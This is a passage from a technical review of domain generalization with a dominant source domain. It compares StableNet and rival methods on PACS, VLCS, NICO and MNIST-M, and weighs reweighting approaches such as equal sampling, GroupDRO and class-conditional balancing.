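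The size of the fall also depends on the baseline, which varies a lot between papers. In the ordinary test with sketches as the target, pooled training with ResNet-18 scored 65.2% in Matsuura and Harada, 67.7% in Carlucci and colleagues, 70.6% in Huang and colleagues and 76.1% in Zhang and colleagues. The fall to 65.8% at 5:1:1 is 10.3 points when measured from the highest of these baselines, but there is no fall when measured from the lowest. The ordinary and unequal tests probably also use different test images, since the unequal tests use only about a fifth of the target domain.

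### When each class has its own dominant domain

In the unbalanced and flexible setting, an image's style helps predict its class in training but is misleading at test time. Accuracy on PACS is much lower in this setting, even when the source domains for each class are roughly equal in size (1:1:1). The table gives percent accuracy over all test images.

| Method | PACS 1:1:1 | 2:1:1 | 3:1:1 | 5:1:1 | VLCS 1:1:1 | 2:1:1 | 3:1:1 | 5:1:1 |
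|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 44.15 | 42.83 | 45.07 | 39.02 | 63.93 | 36.49 | 75.93 | 73.77 |
| JiGen | 44.91 | 40.12 | 44.03 | 40.31 | 69.71 | 37.99 | 76.31 | 76.75 |
| M-ADA | 36.42 | 32.17 | 33.33 | 30.32 | 58.02 | 27.88 | 69.09 | 69.58 |
| DG-MMLD | 57.07 | 51.71 | 52.56 | 42.65 | 70.61 | 41.72 | 78.08 | 78.96 |
| RSC | 43.69 | 41.24 | 44.55 | 39.49 | 66.87 | 30.78 | 75.09 | 74.81 |
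| StableNet | 57.41 | 52.68 | 54.10 | 45.14 | 74.70 | 49.27 | 79.28 | 79.15 |

StableNet ranks first in every column, but on PACS its lead over pooled training shrinks as one domain becomes more dominant, from 13.3 points at 1:1:1 to 6.1 at 5:1:1. The two ratios use the same kinds of test images except for guitars, which are cartoons at 1:1:1 and paintings at 5:1:1. The number of training images falls from 6,025 to 2,857, so the training set is again both smaller and less balanced. The lead may shrink because of the loss of data, since decorrelation reduces the effective sample size, which does more harm when images are scarce.

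DG-MMLD is second in every column, within 2.5 points of StableNet on PACS but up to 7.6 points behind on VLCS. Its high ranking makes sense because the shortcut in this setting is style, which DG-MMLD tries to remove from the features. RSC did worse than pooled training on PACS at every ratio except 5:1:1.

One class in the 2:1:1 version of VLCS shows how strongly an association between domain and class can mislead a network. The class was tested on 83 Caltech images and is probably chairs, if the five classes are numbered alphabetically. Accuracy on these images was 45% with pooled training and 60% with StableNet, but 7% with JiGen and 1% with RSC. In training, 524 of the 684 Caltech images showed people and none showed chairs, so a network that associates the Caltech style with people would get the chairs wrong.

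On NICO, where each class has its own set of contexts, StableNet scored 59.8% at 5:1:1. RSC was second with 57.6%, followed by JiGen (54.4%), pooled training (51.7%), DG-MMLD (47.2%) and M-ADA (40.8%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that DG-MMLD failed because NICO has no clear domains or too many of them to cluster.

### Digits on swapped backgrounds

The MNIST-M tests give the most direct evidence that StableNet's advantage can grow as one domain becomes more dominant. Each row gives accuracy when the dominant background appears in the listed share of a digit's training images. In the first row, the backgrounds are random. The last column shows StableNet's lead over pooled training.

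| Dominant share | Pooled training | JiGen | M-ADA | DG-MMLD | RSC | StableNet | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 96.93 | 97.18 | 95.92 | 96.89 | 96.94 | 97.35 | +0.4 |
| 50% | 93.76 | 94.97 | 94.45 | 94.61 | 93.43 | 95.33 | +1.6 |
| 60% | 91.93 | 92.99 | 92.29 | 92.59 | 89.44 | 93.49 | +1.6 |
| 70% | 88.13 | 90.64 | 88.87 | 89.72 | 85.78 | 91.24 | +3.1 |
| 80% | 81.48 | 78.97 | 85.89 | 88.44 | 81.68 | 87.04 | +5.6 |
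| 90% | 68.43 | 68.79 | 70.32 | 69.13 | 69.15 | 75.69 | +7.3 |
| 95% | 66.11 | 69.34 | 67.08 | 71.39 | 65.12 | 75.46 | +9.4 |

StableNet's lead rises almost steadily from 0.4 points to 9.4. This trend is easier to interpret than the ones above because the shares were set in advance and no class changes its target between rows, as PACS and VLCS classes do. StableNet still misclassifies about a quarter of the digits at 95%, compared with fewer than 3% when the backgrounds are random. DG-MMLD outperformed StableNet at 80%, and both DG-MMLD and JiGen scored slightly higher at 95% than at 90%, which suggests differences of a point or two are noise.

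This evidence does not transfer directly to a dominant domain in PACS, where an unseen style is merely different rather than chosen to mislead.

### Do the explanations fit the numbers?

Zhang and colleagues offer a reason for the weakness of each of three rivals. In each case the reason predicts something about the scores.

They suggest that RSC treats images from the minor domains as outliers and ignores them. At 5:1:1, RSC did better than pooled training on seven of the eight targets, and on the eighth, LabelMe, it was behind by 0.3 points, or about one image. If RSC does ignore these images, this does not seem to do serious harm.

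A weaker version of their claim, that RSC helps less as one domain grows, has mixed support. With sketches as the target, RSC's lead over pooled training shrinks from 4.8 points in the ordinary test to 4.4 at 2:1:1, 1.7 at 3:1:1 and 0.4 at 5:1:1. With paintings as the target, the lead does not shrink. It is 6.8 points in the ordinary test and 7.3 at 5:1:1.

Training on a single domain is the extreme case of dominance. *Style-Hallucinated Dual Consistency Learning* (2022) reports average PACS accuracies for a ResNet-18 trained on one domain and tested on the other three. Pooled training scored 58.9%, JiGen 59.4% and RSC 59.7%, so RSC's advantage over pooled training shrank to 0.8 points. Pooled training reached 72.9% at 5:1:1, which suggests that adding a few hundred images from each minor domain improves accuracy substantially. However, the single-domain average covers all 12 source-target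 pairs, while the 5:1:1 average covers only four combinations.

RSC fell below pooled training on MNIST-M at 50%, 60%, 70% and 95%. If neglect of the minor backgrounds were the cause, the deficit should grow as those backgrounds become rarer, but it shrank from about 2.4 points at 60% and 70% to 1.0 at 95%. RSC may instead be removing the strongest features whether they belong to the digit or the background, which would force a network that relies mainly on the digit to use the background more. This would fit the deficits at 60% and 70%, though not the much smaller one at 50%. Measuring accuracy on new images from the minor domains would test both explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report accuracy only on the target domain.

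Their explanation for DG-MMLD is that the minor domains provide too little supervision for the network to learn which features are irrelevant. The PACS results fit this explanation. DG-MMLD beat pooled training by 2.7 points at 2:1:1 and 2.5 at 3:1:1 but was 0.3 behind at 5:1:1. In the flexible PACS tests, the gap between StableNet and DG-MMLD also widened from 0.3 points at 1:1:1 to 2.5 at 5:1:1. The VLCS results do not fit, since DG-MMLD was 1.8 points behind pooled training at 3:1:1 but slightly ahead at 5:1:1.

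Matsuura and Harada also anticipated part of the problem. They weighted the second network's loss by the inverse of each cluster's size, because otherwise the network could give the same answer for every image. Small clusters therefore count as much as large ones in that part of training. But weighting cannot add variety, and 400 cartoons show fewer kinds of cartoon than 2,000. The clusters also may not match the domains. The ordinary PACS score that Zhang and colleagues quote comes from a version that used two clusters for three source domains, so it had to merge two domains or divide them in some other way.

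The explanation for M-ADA is the least convincing. Zhang and colleagues argue that altering images neither reduces the dominant domain's influence nor increases that of the minor domains. But a dominant domain cannot be the main reason for M-ADA's weakness, because M-ADA trails pooled training by more in the ordinary test, where no domain dominates (6.7 points on PACS and 22.0 on VLCS), than at 5:1:1 (4.9 and 8.2).

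A more likely explanation is that M-ADA suits these datasets poorly. Qiao and colleagues tested it on digits, corrupted small photographs and synthetic street scenes. It averaged 59.5% when trained on one set of digits and tested on four others, compared with 49.3% for pooled training. Its VLCS scores in the StableNet comparison are erratic, at 50.5% in the ordinary test but 64.3% at 2:1:1, where it had much less data. Zhang and colleagues say all their ordinary PACS results come from the original papers, but Qiao and colleagues did not test on PACS, so the source of the 73.2% is unclear.

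M-ADA's failure is weak evidence against data augmentation in general. In the single-domain PACS test, *Style-Hallucinated Dual Consistency Learning* generated new styles during training and reached 65.8%, 6.9 points above pooled training. The StableNet comparison did not include a method of this kind.

### Tuning and chance

Zhang and colleagues ran JiGen, DG-MMLD and RSC with the original code and published settings. This is a reasonable way to avoid handicapping competing methods, but those settings were for ordinary domain sizes and, on VLCS, for AlexNet, an older network. StableNet had an advantage because its developers were working on the unequal tests, and they warn that it needs careful tuning.

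Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. When Huang and colleagues varied the share of features that RSC discards, its average accuracy on ordinary PACS ranged from 81.97% to 83.95%. Applying RSC to fewer images in each batch and discarding features in a second way raised it to 85.15%. These results span 3.2 points, close to StableNet's 3.6-point lead over RSC at 5:1:1. Huang and colleagues compared these versions by accuracy on the target domains, which a developer could not do in practice, so 85.15% is probably optimistic. RSC's narrow win over StableNet in the ordinary test is therefore weak evidence that RSC is the better method there.

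It is also unclear which learning rates Zhang and colleagues used for the competing methods. They give a rate of 0.01 for all methods on PACS and VLCS, but also say that they kept each competing method's published settings. For ResNet-18 on PACS, the published rates were 0.001 for JiGen and DG-MMLD and 0.004 for RSC. On VLCS, Matsuura and Harada lowered DG-MMLD's rate to 0.0001 because a higher one made the network overfit the source domains. If Zhang and colleagues ran DG-MMLD at 0.01 on VLCS, they used 100 times the recommended rate.

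Each score in the unbalanced setting is an average of three runs, reported without error bars. At 5:1:1, the choice of test images alone gives the difference between two methods' averages a standard error of up to about 1.3 points on PACS and 1.7 on VLCS. The true values are probably smaller, because two methods tend to fail on the same images. StableNet's lead over pooled training is several times larger than these standard errors. Its lead over the runner-up is 3.6 points on PACS and 3.4 on VLCS, which for VLCS is only about twice the upper estimate of the standard error.

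Results also vary between training runs. For StableNet, the only evidence of how much they vary is in the code repository, *StableNet*, which lists the accuracy of ten released models. All ten beat the published averages for the same tests, by 0.1 to 2.0 points. On sketches at 5:1:1, for instance, the released model scored 71.0%, while the published average is 70.1%. The developers probably released their best runs, in which case runs of the same method can differ by a point or more.

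Other work suggests that accuracy can vary far more when the data is very unequal. In Cao and colleagues' Duality tests, where both domains and classes are unequal, pooled training reached 74.2% ± 11.2 accuracy on one VLCS target, but the margin on another target was only 0.3. These margins may not apply to StableNet's tests, because Duality is harsher than a 5:1:1 split. However, StableNet's results come from three runs and have no error bars, so we cannot rule out a large margin there.

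### Methods and tests that are missing

Zhang and colleagues left every method that needs domain labels out of their unbalanced tests. They included four of these methods in the ordinary PACS test, where they scored between 80.7% and 81.7%, ahead of pooled training but behind StableNet and RSC. The omission fits the premise that the domains are hidden. But many developers know which hospital or camera an image came from, and they cannot tell from this comparison whether StableNet is better than drawing the same number of images from each source.

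Domain labels may add little when the domains are similar in size. When Matsuura and Harada replaced their clusters with the true domain labels in an AlexNet test on PACS, average accuracy fell from 74.4% to 74.1%. They did not repeat the test with a dominant domain, where clusters and true domains are more likely to differ.

No later paper appears to have reused the StableNet splits or reproduced these scores, although the split files are public. Later researchers have built their own unequal datasets instead. *Test-Time Style Shifting* (2023), for example, tests on two altered versions of PACS and VLCS. In one, the source domains have unequal amounts of data. In the other, each class comes from only one source domain, so three of the seven PACS classes might appear only as photographs, two only as cartoons and two only as sketches. Scores on such datasets cannot confirm or refute the StableNet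 figures because the training images differ.

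## Can reweighting domains or examples correct the bias?

A developer who knows which domain each image came from can stop a large domain from dominating the loss by drawing the same number of images from every domain at each training step. More elaborate methods adjust the weights during training, or weight images by the suspected spurious feature instead of by domain. Researchers have tested very few of these methods with one dominant domain, so much of the evidence is indirect.

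### Drawing equally from every domain

With $D$ source domains, equal sampling replaces the pooled loss with the average of the domain averages:

$$\sum_d \frac{n_d}{n}R_d\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{1}{D}\sum_d R_d$$

When three training domains have sizes in the ratio 5:1:1, weighting them equally reduces the dominant domain's share of the loss from 71% to 33% and raises each minor domain's share from 14% to 33%. Each image from a minor domain then counts five times as much as an image from the dominant one.

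DomainBed, the test suite released by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, samples equally from each training domain by default, so what it calls ERM minimizes the equal-domain loss rather than the pooled one. Scores for ordinary training in papers that use DomainBed, such as that of Cao and colleagues, therefore already include this correction. Cao and colleagues also selected models using a validation set with equal numbers of examples from each domain, so a large domain could not dominate that choice either.

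Equal sampling repeats images from small domains but adds no new ones. Cao and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps with 32 images per source domain, which is 160,000 draws from each. On StableNet's 5:1:1 split with sketches as the target, that schedule would show each of the 2,048 paintings about 78 times, and each of the 405 photographs and 405 cartoons about 395 times. The effective sample size is

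$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{D^2}{\sum_d 1/n_d}$$

or about 1,660 of the 2,858 images. More paintings would hardly help. With 405 images in each minor domain, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1,823 however many paintings there are.

In the example with cows and camels, equal sampling removes the link between background and class only because the domains happen to cancel out. Suppose instead that the background agreed with the class in 90%, 70% and 50% of the images in the three domains. Agreement across the pool would be 81% with 5:1:1 sampling and 70% with equal sampling. Weighting whole domains can only produce an average between the lowest and highest domain's agreement, so the developer would have to discard the first two domains to reach 50%.

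Cao and colleagues tested equal sampling by comparing training with and without it on OfficeHome, a set of images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. They trained with balanced softmax, which adjusts the class scores for how common each class is. The table shows percent accuracy in their two harsher designs, TotalHeavyTail (very unequal classes) and Duality (unequal classes and domains).

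| Classes | TotalHeavyTail, without | TotalHeavyTail, with | Duality, without | Duality, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48.4 | 48.6 | 51.9 | 52.8 |
| Common | 69.1 | 69.5 | 65.4 | 67.4 |
| Medium | 61.8 | 61.9 | 59.1 | 62.1 |
| Rare | 32.4 | 33.0 | 43.7 | 44.4 |

Cao and colleagues attribute the tiny effect under TotalHeavyTail to the severe class imbalance, which makes telling the classes apart the main difficulty. A simpler explanation is that the largest OfficeHome source domain in that design is only 1.2 to 1.8 times the size of the smallest, so equal sampling changes the weights very little. Under Duality, the largest is 7 to 14 times the size of the smallest, and the average gain is 0.9 points. That is about one and a half times the combined margin of error, so the gain is probably real but small for such unequal domains.

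Repeating the same few images may be part of the reason. Under Duality, Cao and colleagues also measured accuracy on new images from the smallest source domain. Ordinary training with equal sampling reached between 76% and 80% on PACS, but only 34% on VLCS when PASCAL VOC was the target. The VLCS figure partly reflects uneven classes. Even so, giving the smallest domain a third of the loss did not make the model reliable on it.

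Nobody has published the same comparison for the 5:1:1 versions of PACS and VLCS.

### Raising the weight of the worst domain

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, changes the weights during training. It minimizes the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\min_f\;\max_d\;R_d(f)$$

In practice, the program keeps a weight $q_d$ for each group and updates it at every step according to the group's loss:

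$$q_d\leftarrow\frac{q_d\,e^{\eta R_d}}{\sum_{d'}q_{d'}\,e^{\eta R_{d'}}}$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and one domain's loss stays 0.5 above the others, its weight relative to theirs grows by about 0.5% per step and is about 148 times as large after 1,000 steps.

GroupDRO works well in the cow and camel example. A classifier that relies on the background is wrong for 10% of the images in domain A and 90% in domain C, whereas one that relies on shape is wrong for 20% in every domain. GroupDRO optimizes only for the worst domain, so it selects the shape classifier at any domain ratio, even 20:1:1.

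A domain can also have a high loss for reasons that no classifier can fix. Suppose there are two classes and 20% of the labels in one domain are wrong. Unless the network memorizes the wrong labels, the average loss in that domain cannot fall below about 0.5, while the loss in a clean domain can approach zero. GroupDRO then moves nearly all the weight to the mislabeled domain.

Tiny domains cause the opposite problem. A network can quickly memorize a few dozen images, which brings the domain's training loss close to zero. GroupDRO sets weights from the training loss, so it lowers the domain's weight even though the loss on new images from that domain may still be high, as it was for the smallest domain in Cao and colleagues' small PACS experiment.

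GroupDRO has shown little benefit when the groups are domains. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists 84.4% for GroupDRO and 85.5% for ordinary training on standard PACS, and 76.7% and 77.5% on VLCS. In GINIDG, the mildest of the unequal designs that Cao and colleagues used, GroupDRO scored 79.7% on PACS against 82.2% for ordinary training, but 75.7% against 74.4% on VLCS. Both methods sampled the domains equally in that test, so the comparison measures only what GroupDRO adds to equal sampling.

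GroupDRO does much better when the groups are combinations of class and spurious feature. Waterbirds has four such groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, report worst-group accuracy of 72.6% with ordinary training and 91.4% with GroupDRO. These groups separate out the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, so GroupDRO can give them more weight. When the groups are domains, an exception gets the same weight as any other image in its domain. GroupDRO's poor results on PACS may therefore be due more to the choice of groups than to the algorithm.

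### Learning the weights from a balanced subset

Kim and colleagues train a second, very small network to choose the weights. This weighting network has two layers, takes an image's current loss and its domain label, and gives the image a weight between 0 and 1. A small subset of the training data with equal numbers from every domain and class acts as the guide. Each round has three steps:

1. Update the classifier on a batch of ordinary training images, using the current weights.
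2. Measure this trial classifier's loss on the balanced subset, and adjust the weighting network to reduce it.
3. Return the classifier to its state before the trial, and update it again with the new weights.

The balanced subset gives some protection against noisy domains. If giving more weight to high-loss examples from one domain makes the classifier worse on the subset, the weighting network can learn to give them little or no weight. But its only inputs are the loss and the domain, so it gives a mislabelled image the same weight as a difficult one with the same loss in the same domain.

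The subset has 12 images for each pairing of domain and class, drawn from 30% of the training data. If a pairing has fewer than 12 images to draw from, the program repeats some. The SUN domain has only 14 birds in its training part, so the 30% would include about four, and the program would have to repeat them to fill the 12 places.

Kim and colleagues added the weighting to two existing methods, RSC and MLDG, and tested them on ordinary VLCS with AlexNet. RSC hides the strongest features during training, while MLDG trains for generalization by treating some source domains as unseen. The table orders the targets by how unequal the source domains are.

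| Target | Variance in source size | RSC | RSC, weighted | MLDG | MLDG, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 0.016 | 97.61 | 96.47 | 94.40 | 95.05 |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.150 | 73.93 | 72.59 | 67.70 | 67.45 |
| SUN | 0.160 | 68.32 | 68.68 | 65.90 | 66.08 |
| LabelMe | 0.169 | 61.86 | 65.85 | 61.30 | 63.97 |
| Average | | 75.43 | 75.90 | 72.30 | 73.14 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the method helps most when the source domains are unequal. The evidence comes almost entirely from one target, LabelMe, and the results have no error bars. With RSC, weighting added 4.0 points on LabelMe but lowered the average of the other three targets by 0.7. The variance in source size is almost the same for PASCAL VOC as for SUN and LabelMe, yet weighting made results on PASCAL VOC slightly worse with both methods.

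The LabelMe test has no dominant domain either, since its sources are two large domains of similar size (PASCAL VOC and SUN) and a small one (Caltech). Each batch already has 128 images from every source, so the learned weights can only correct problems that equal sampling doesn't, such as class imbalance within a domain.

In an ablation, the weighting network improved RSC's average only when it received the domain label as well as the loss. With the loss alone, the average was 74.30%, which is 1.1 points below RSC without weighting. With both, it was 75.90%. A high loss seems to be a poor guide to an image's importance unless the network also receives the image's domain.

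### Weighting by the spurious feature

Weighting by domain corrects a spurious association with a background or colour only indirectly. Several methods instead estimate the spurious feature and give more weight to images whose class rarely occurs with that feature. Some of these methods, like StableNet, need no domain labels, but unlike StableNet they don't try to remove associations between useful features.

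Qin and colleagues borrow the propensity score from causal statistics. Let $C$ be the genuine feature of an image and $S$ its spurious one. The image's loss gets the weight

$$\frac{1}{P(C=c\mid S=s)}$$

In the earlier set of 100 cows and camels, nine out of ten animals on grass are cows, so a cow on grass gets a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and a camel on grass gets 1/0.1, or 10. These are twice the weights that made animal and background independent.

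Real images do not come with $C$ and $S$ marked, so Qin and colleagues split each image into its fine detail, such as edges, and its broad patches of light and colour. They treat the fine detail as genuine and the rest as spurious, pass both through the network, and cluster the resulting features to estimate the probabilities. They also make extra training images by blending the broad patches of one image into another. This split would count a black dog's colour as spurious, but not the direction a sketched horse faces, because that appears in the edges.

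The method calculates its weighted loss separately in each domain, so it needs domain labels. Qin and colleagues tested it on ordinary benchmarks without varying the domain sizes. Adding it to a method that balances the images in each batch raised average accuracy over six datasets from 72.3% to 73.4%. The gains on PACS (85.2% to 86.3%) and VLCS (76.1% to 77.1%) are smaller than the new scores' margins of error (1.2 and 2.2 points).

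Their ablation suggests that the weights did little by themselves. With the weighted loss but without the blended images, accuracy was 85.4% on PACS and 75.7% on VLCS, which is 0.2 points above and 0.4 points below the starting method. With the blended images alone, both scores fell. Only the combination helped, perhaps because blending creates pairings of object and style that the training data lacks. Qin and colleagues also warn that very small propensity scores make the estimates erratic, since a camel on grass with a probability of 0.01, for example, would get a weight of 100.

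*Class-conditional balancing* needs neither domain labels nor labels for the spurious feature. Zhao, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*, start from the idea that a feature cannot help to predict the class if it is distributed in the same way in every class. If 90% of the cows but only 50% of all the animals are on grass, the method gives cows on sand more weight until half of the weighted cows are on grass too. Within class $c$, it looks for weights $w_c$ that minimize

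$$\|\mu_c(w_c)-\bar\mu\|^2+d\big(\Sigma_c(w_c),\bar\Sigma\big)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the weighted mean and covariance of the features in that class, $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\Sigma$ are the same quantities for all the images, and $d$ measures how far apart two covariance matrices are. The weights in each class add up to 1, so the method balances the classes as well.

Applying this to every feature would backfire. Cows and camels should differ in shape, and making their shapes match would give most of the weight to cows that look like camels. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculate the weights from a deliberately bad network. They train it on about half the data, because they found that the shortcut dominates the features more when there is less data, and they push it to group images of the same class closely together. They then train a new network on the weighted images. The approach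 depends on the bad network having learned the shortcut and little else.

Zhao and Zhang consider one mean and one covariance too simple a description of each class, so they instead sort the images into a grid by true class and by the class that a biased network predicts. To get this network, they train a biased network on 10% of the data, keep the half of each class that it classifies most confidently, and train another biased network on those images. They usually repeat this three times. If the last network labels a picture of a cow as a camel, the picture presumably has a background typical of camels. A formula then gives the weight for each cell of the grid.

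The table shows accuracy in the worst group on three standard tests of spurious associations: Waterbirds, CelebA (hair colour and gender) and CivilComments (toxic online comments and mentions of identity).

| Method | Needs labels for the spurious feature | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 72.6 | 47.2 | 66.7 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 91.4 | 88.9 | 73.7 |
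| Class-conditional balancing | No | 90.5 | 85.3 | 75.0 |
| Fine-grained version | No | 90.6 | 89.2 | 78.5 |

These are large gains, and they come without any labels for the spurious feature. The formula is also more aggressive than its purpose requires. If $M$ is the number of images in a cell, $P$ the cell's share of its class, and $q$ the share of all images with the same spurious feature, each image gets the weight

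$$\frac{q}{P\,M}$$

The factor $q/P$ alone would match the classes, and dividing by $M$ as well overcorrects. Waterbirds has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, so the background agrees with the bird in 95% of the images. With these weights, those images make up only 5% of the total weight. A waterbird on land gets about 1,200 times the weight of a landbird on land, in line with the ratio of 1,000 that Zhao and Zhang mention. They justify the strong weights by arguing that the majority images are also more varied, so equal total weights are not enough.

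Neither version has been tested with a dominant domain. Both sets of tests use one or two known shortcuts in a single collection of images or text, except for the digit and small-photo tests, which use a colour or type of noise that matches the class at least 95% of the time. The 5:1:1 version of PACS would be harder. When sketches are the target, a tenth of its training images is about 286, spread over seven classes, and a network trained on so few would make many mistakes unrelated to any shortcut. Zhao and Zhang acknowledge that their method may work poorly when the biased network's errors do not reveal the bias.

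### Weighting classifiers instead of images

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, leave the training images alone and weight whole classifiers when the model meets a new domain. Their method, LADDER, trains one part of the network to describe the content of an image and another to describe its style. It then fits a separate classifier for each source domain, based on content only. At test time, the program measures the distance $d_e$ between the style of the target images and the style of each source domain $e$, and combines the classifiers for the nearest domains with the weights

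$$w_e=\frac{e^{-d_e/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}}$$

A small $\tau$ puts almost all the weight on the closest domain, and a large one makes the weights nearly equal.

LADDER needs domain labels in training. At test time it also needs a set of unlabelled images from the target domain, which the usual definition of domain generalization does not allow. It assumes that domains with similar styles have similar links between content and class. If that is wrong, the nearest classifier may be the most misleading one.

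Each classifier in this design trains on its own domain, so a large domain cannot dominate the training of the other classifiers. Jiang and colleagues also average the losses for the shared parts of the network over domains, so each domain counts equally there. Small domains are still a weak point, because one term in their error bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest source domain. Going from three domains of 953 images each to the 5:1:1 split of 2,048, 405 and 405 raises this term by about half, although the total number of images is almost the same.

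The weights helped much more on iWildCam than on FMoW, the other real dataset. On FMoW, satellite images that Jiang and colleagues divided by year, LADDER scored 50.2%, compared with 49.7% with equal classifier weights and 46.7% for ordinary training. On iWildCam, wildlife photographs from 64 camera locations, it scored 61.7%, compared with 44.4% with equal weights and 42.3% for ordinary training. The iWildCam gain came mainly from common species. When every species counted equally, LADDER scored about the same as ordinary training.

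Some iWildCam locations have far more images than others, but Jiang and colleagues did not vary the number of images per location, so their results don't show that the gain came from handling unequal domains. The method would also have fewer and less similar domains to draw on in PACS. A new camera location may well resemble one of 64 others, but sketches do not closely resemble photographs, paintings or cartoons.

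### Do weights matter to a network that can fit every image?

A more basic objection to weighting images in training is that a large network can usually fit its whole training set, and if it trains long enough, the weights may stop making a difference.

The reason lies in the shape of the loss. Let $m$ be an image's margin, the amount by which the score for the correct class exceeds the score for the other. Once the margin is fairly large, the standard loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

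$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

An image with a weight of 5 therefore behaves like an ordinary image whose margin is smaller by $\ln 5$, or 1.6. That difference is large when typical margins are around 3 but hardly matters when they are around 30. A network that classifies every training image correctly can keep reducing the loss by enlarging all its margins, and the effect of any fixed weight fades as the margins grow. This is why simple linear models eventually reach the same max-margin boundary whatever the weights, as long as none is zero. Equal sampling has the same average effect on training as weighting, so the same objection applies to it.

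The CelebA experiments of Sagawa and colleagues fit this account, since extra weight for the smaller groups did not rescue their largest networks.

The weights may still matter in practice because training stops after a finite number of steps. In those linear models, margins grow only with the logarithm of training time, and Cao and colleagues stopped at 5,000 steps. Weights can also keep their influence if a penalty on large parameters stops the margins from growing, or if some images are too ambiguous to fit.

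The effect of larger weights also lasts longer. A weight ratio of 1,200, like the one on Waterbirds, shifts the margin by 7.1, while equal sampling at 5:1:1 is milder and shifts it by 1.6. Zhao and Zhang provide some evidence that such strong weighting is useful. On coloured digits where 5% of the training images broke the association, their method scored 98.3% and GroupDRO 84.2% when both used the same human labels for the spurious feature. On small photographs with the same share of exceptions, the scores were 78.5% and 57.3%.

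Developers can also discard images from the dominant domain. This changes which images determine the boundary, so its effect does not fade with training. Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding majority examples worked for large models where weighting had failed. But in the 5:1:1 version of PACS with sketches as the target, making the domains equal in size would leave only 1,215 of the 2,858 images.

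The results on Waterbirds and CelebA show that weights affect deep networks as they are trained in practice. With the fine-grained weights, accuracy in CelebA's worst group was 89%, far above what Sagawa and colleagues' large networks achieved with weights on the same dataset. The two experiments differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Zhao and Zhang kept the version of the model that did best on its worst class in validation. This can favour a version from before the weights lost their effect.

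The same experiments suggest that the weights only partly determine what the network learns. On Waterbirds, the fine-grained weights reverse the association between bird and background, so a network that followed the weighted data might learn the reversed shortcut and fail on ordinary landbirds on land. With human labels for the background, the method instead reached about 92% accuracy both overall and in the worst group. Perhaps the network soon fitted the 56 waterbirds on land, and their loss became so small that even a huge weight had little effect. Or the birds may be easy enough to recognize that the network needed neither the original shortcut nor the reversed one.

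Reweighting may also harm the features a model learns, even when the weights work as intended. Obuchi and Tanaka (2024), in *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification*, studied a linear model that has to find the direction separating two clusters of points, one per class, with many more points in one cluster than in the other. If the clusters are equally spread out and the boundary lies halfway between their centres, the model finds the direction most accurately without reweighting, however unequal the class sizes are. The derivation uses a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with it closely.

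The result makes sense because every point, from either class, gives equally noisy information about the same direction, so uneven weights only reduce the effective sample size. This condition fails when unequal domains carry different spurious associations, because an image from a minor domain then provides information that the dominant domain lacks. The theory therefore does not rule out domain weights, but it suggests that they reduce accuracy when the dominant domain is not misleading.

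Obuchi and Tanaka wanted to explain an earlier finding in image recognition that the best results came from training the whole network without resampling and then retraining only the last layer on balanced classes. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) addresses spurious features in a similar way, by retraining the last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Zhao and Zhang list its worst-group accuracy as 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, close to or above GroupDRO's. So a network trained on biased data can still learn the features it needs, and much of the harm may arise in how the last layer combines them. A developer with a 5:1:1 dataset could set aside a few images from each domain, train on the rest without weights, and then retrain the last layer on equal numbers of held-out images from each domain.

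## What if class proportions also differ between domains?

When domains differ in both size and class proportions, correcting one imbalance can leave the other in place. Take the two hospitals in the example from Cao and colleagues, one with mostly pneumonia cases and the other with mostly enlarged hearts. Suppose the first hospital is five times as large, with these invented counts of scans:

| | Pneumonia | Enlarged heart |
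|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 4,500 | 500 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 900 |

A model that recognized only the hospital, perhaps from a mark left by its scanner, would be right about 5,400 of the 6,000 scans, or 90%. Its weighted accuracy would still be 90% if the hospitals had equal weight, 81% if the diseases did, and 50%, no better than chance, if all four combinations of hospital and disease did. But that last weighting gives the 100 pneumonia scans from hospital B a quarter of the total weight and reduces the effective sample size to 1,200.

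Many domain generalization methods instead make the features from different domains look alike, so that the model cannot tell the domains apart. Here that would backfire. If the features had exactly the same distribution in both hospitals, any classifier using them would answer "pneumonia" for the same proportion $p$ of scans in each. The true proportions are 90% and 10%, so the error rates would be at least

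$$|0.9-p|\ \text{in A}\qquad\text{and}\qquad|p-0.1|\ \text{in B}$$

These add up to at least 80%, so the average error of the two hospitals cannot be below 40%. The hospitals' difference in size can hide the problem. With $p$ at 90%, the classifier could be right about every scan in hospital A and wrong about 80% of those in B, yet its error over all 6,000 scans would be only 13%.

Cao and colleagues tested a similar case on PACS. People were the most common class in one domain and a rare class in another, and the most common class had 400 times as many images as the rarest. The model separated the classes in validation images less well than with balanced data, and aligning the domains made the separation worse. They also found that each domain's largest class lay closest to the average of the domain's features. This finding adds little, because a class with most of the images largely determines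 the average.

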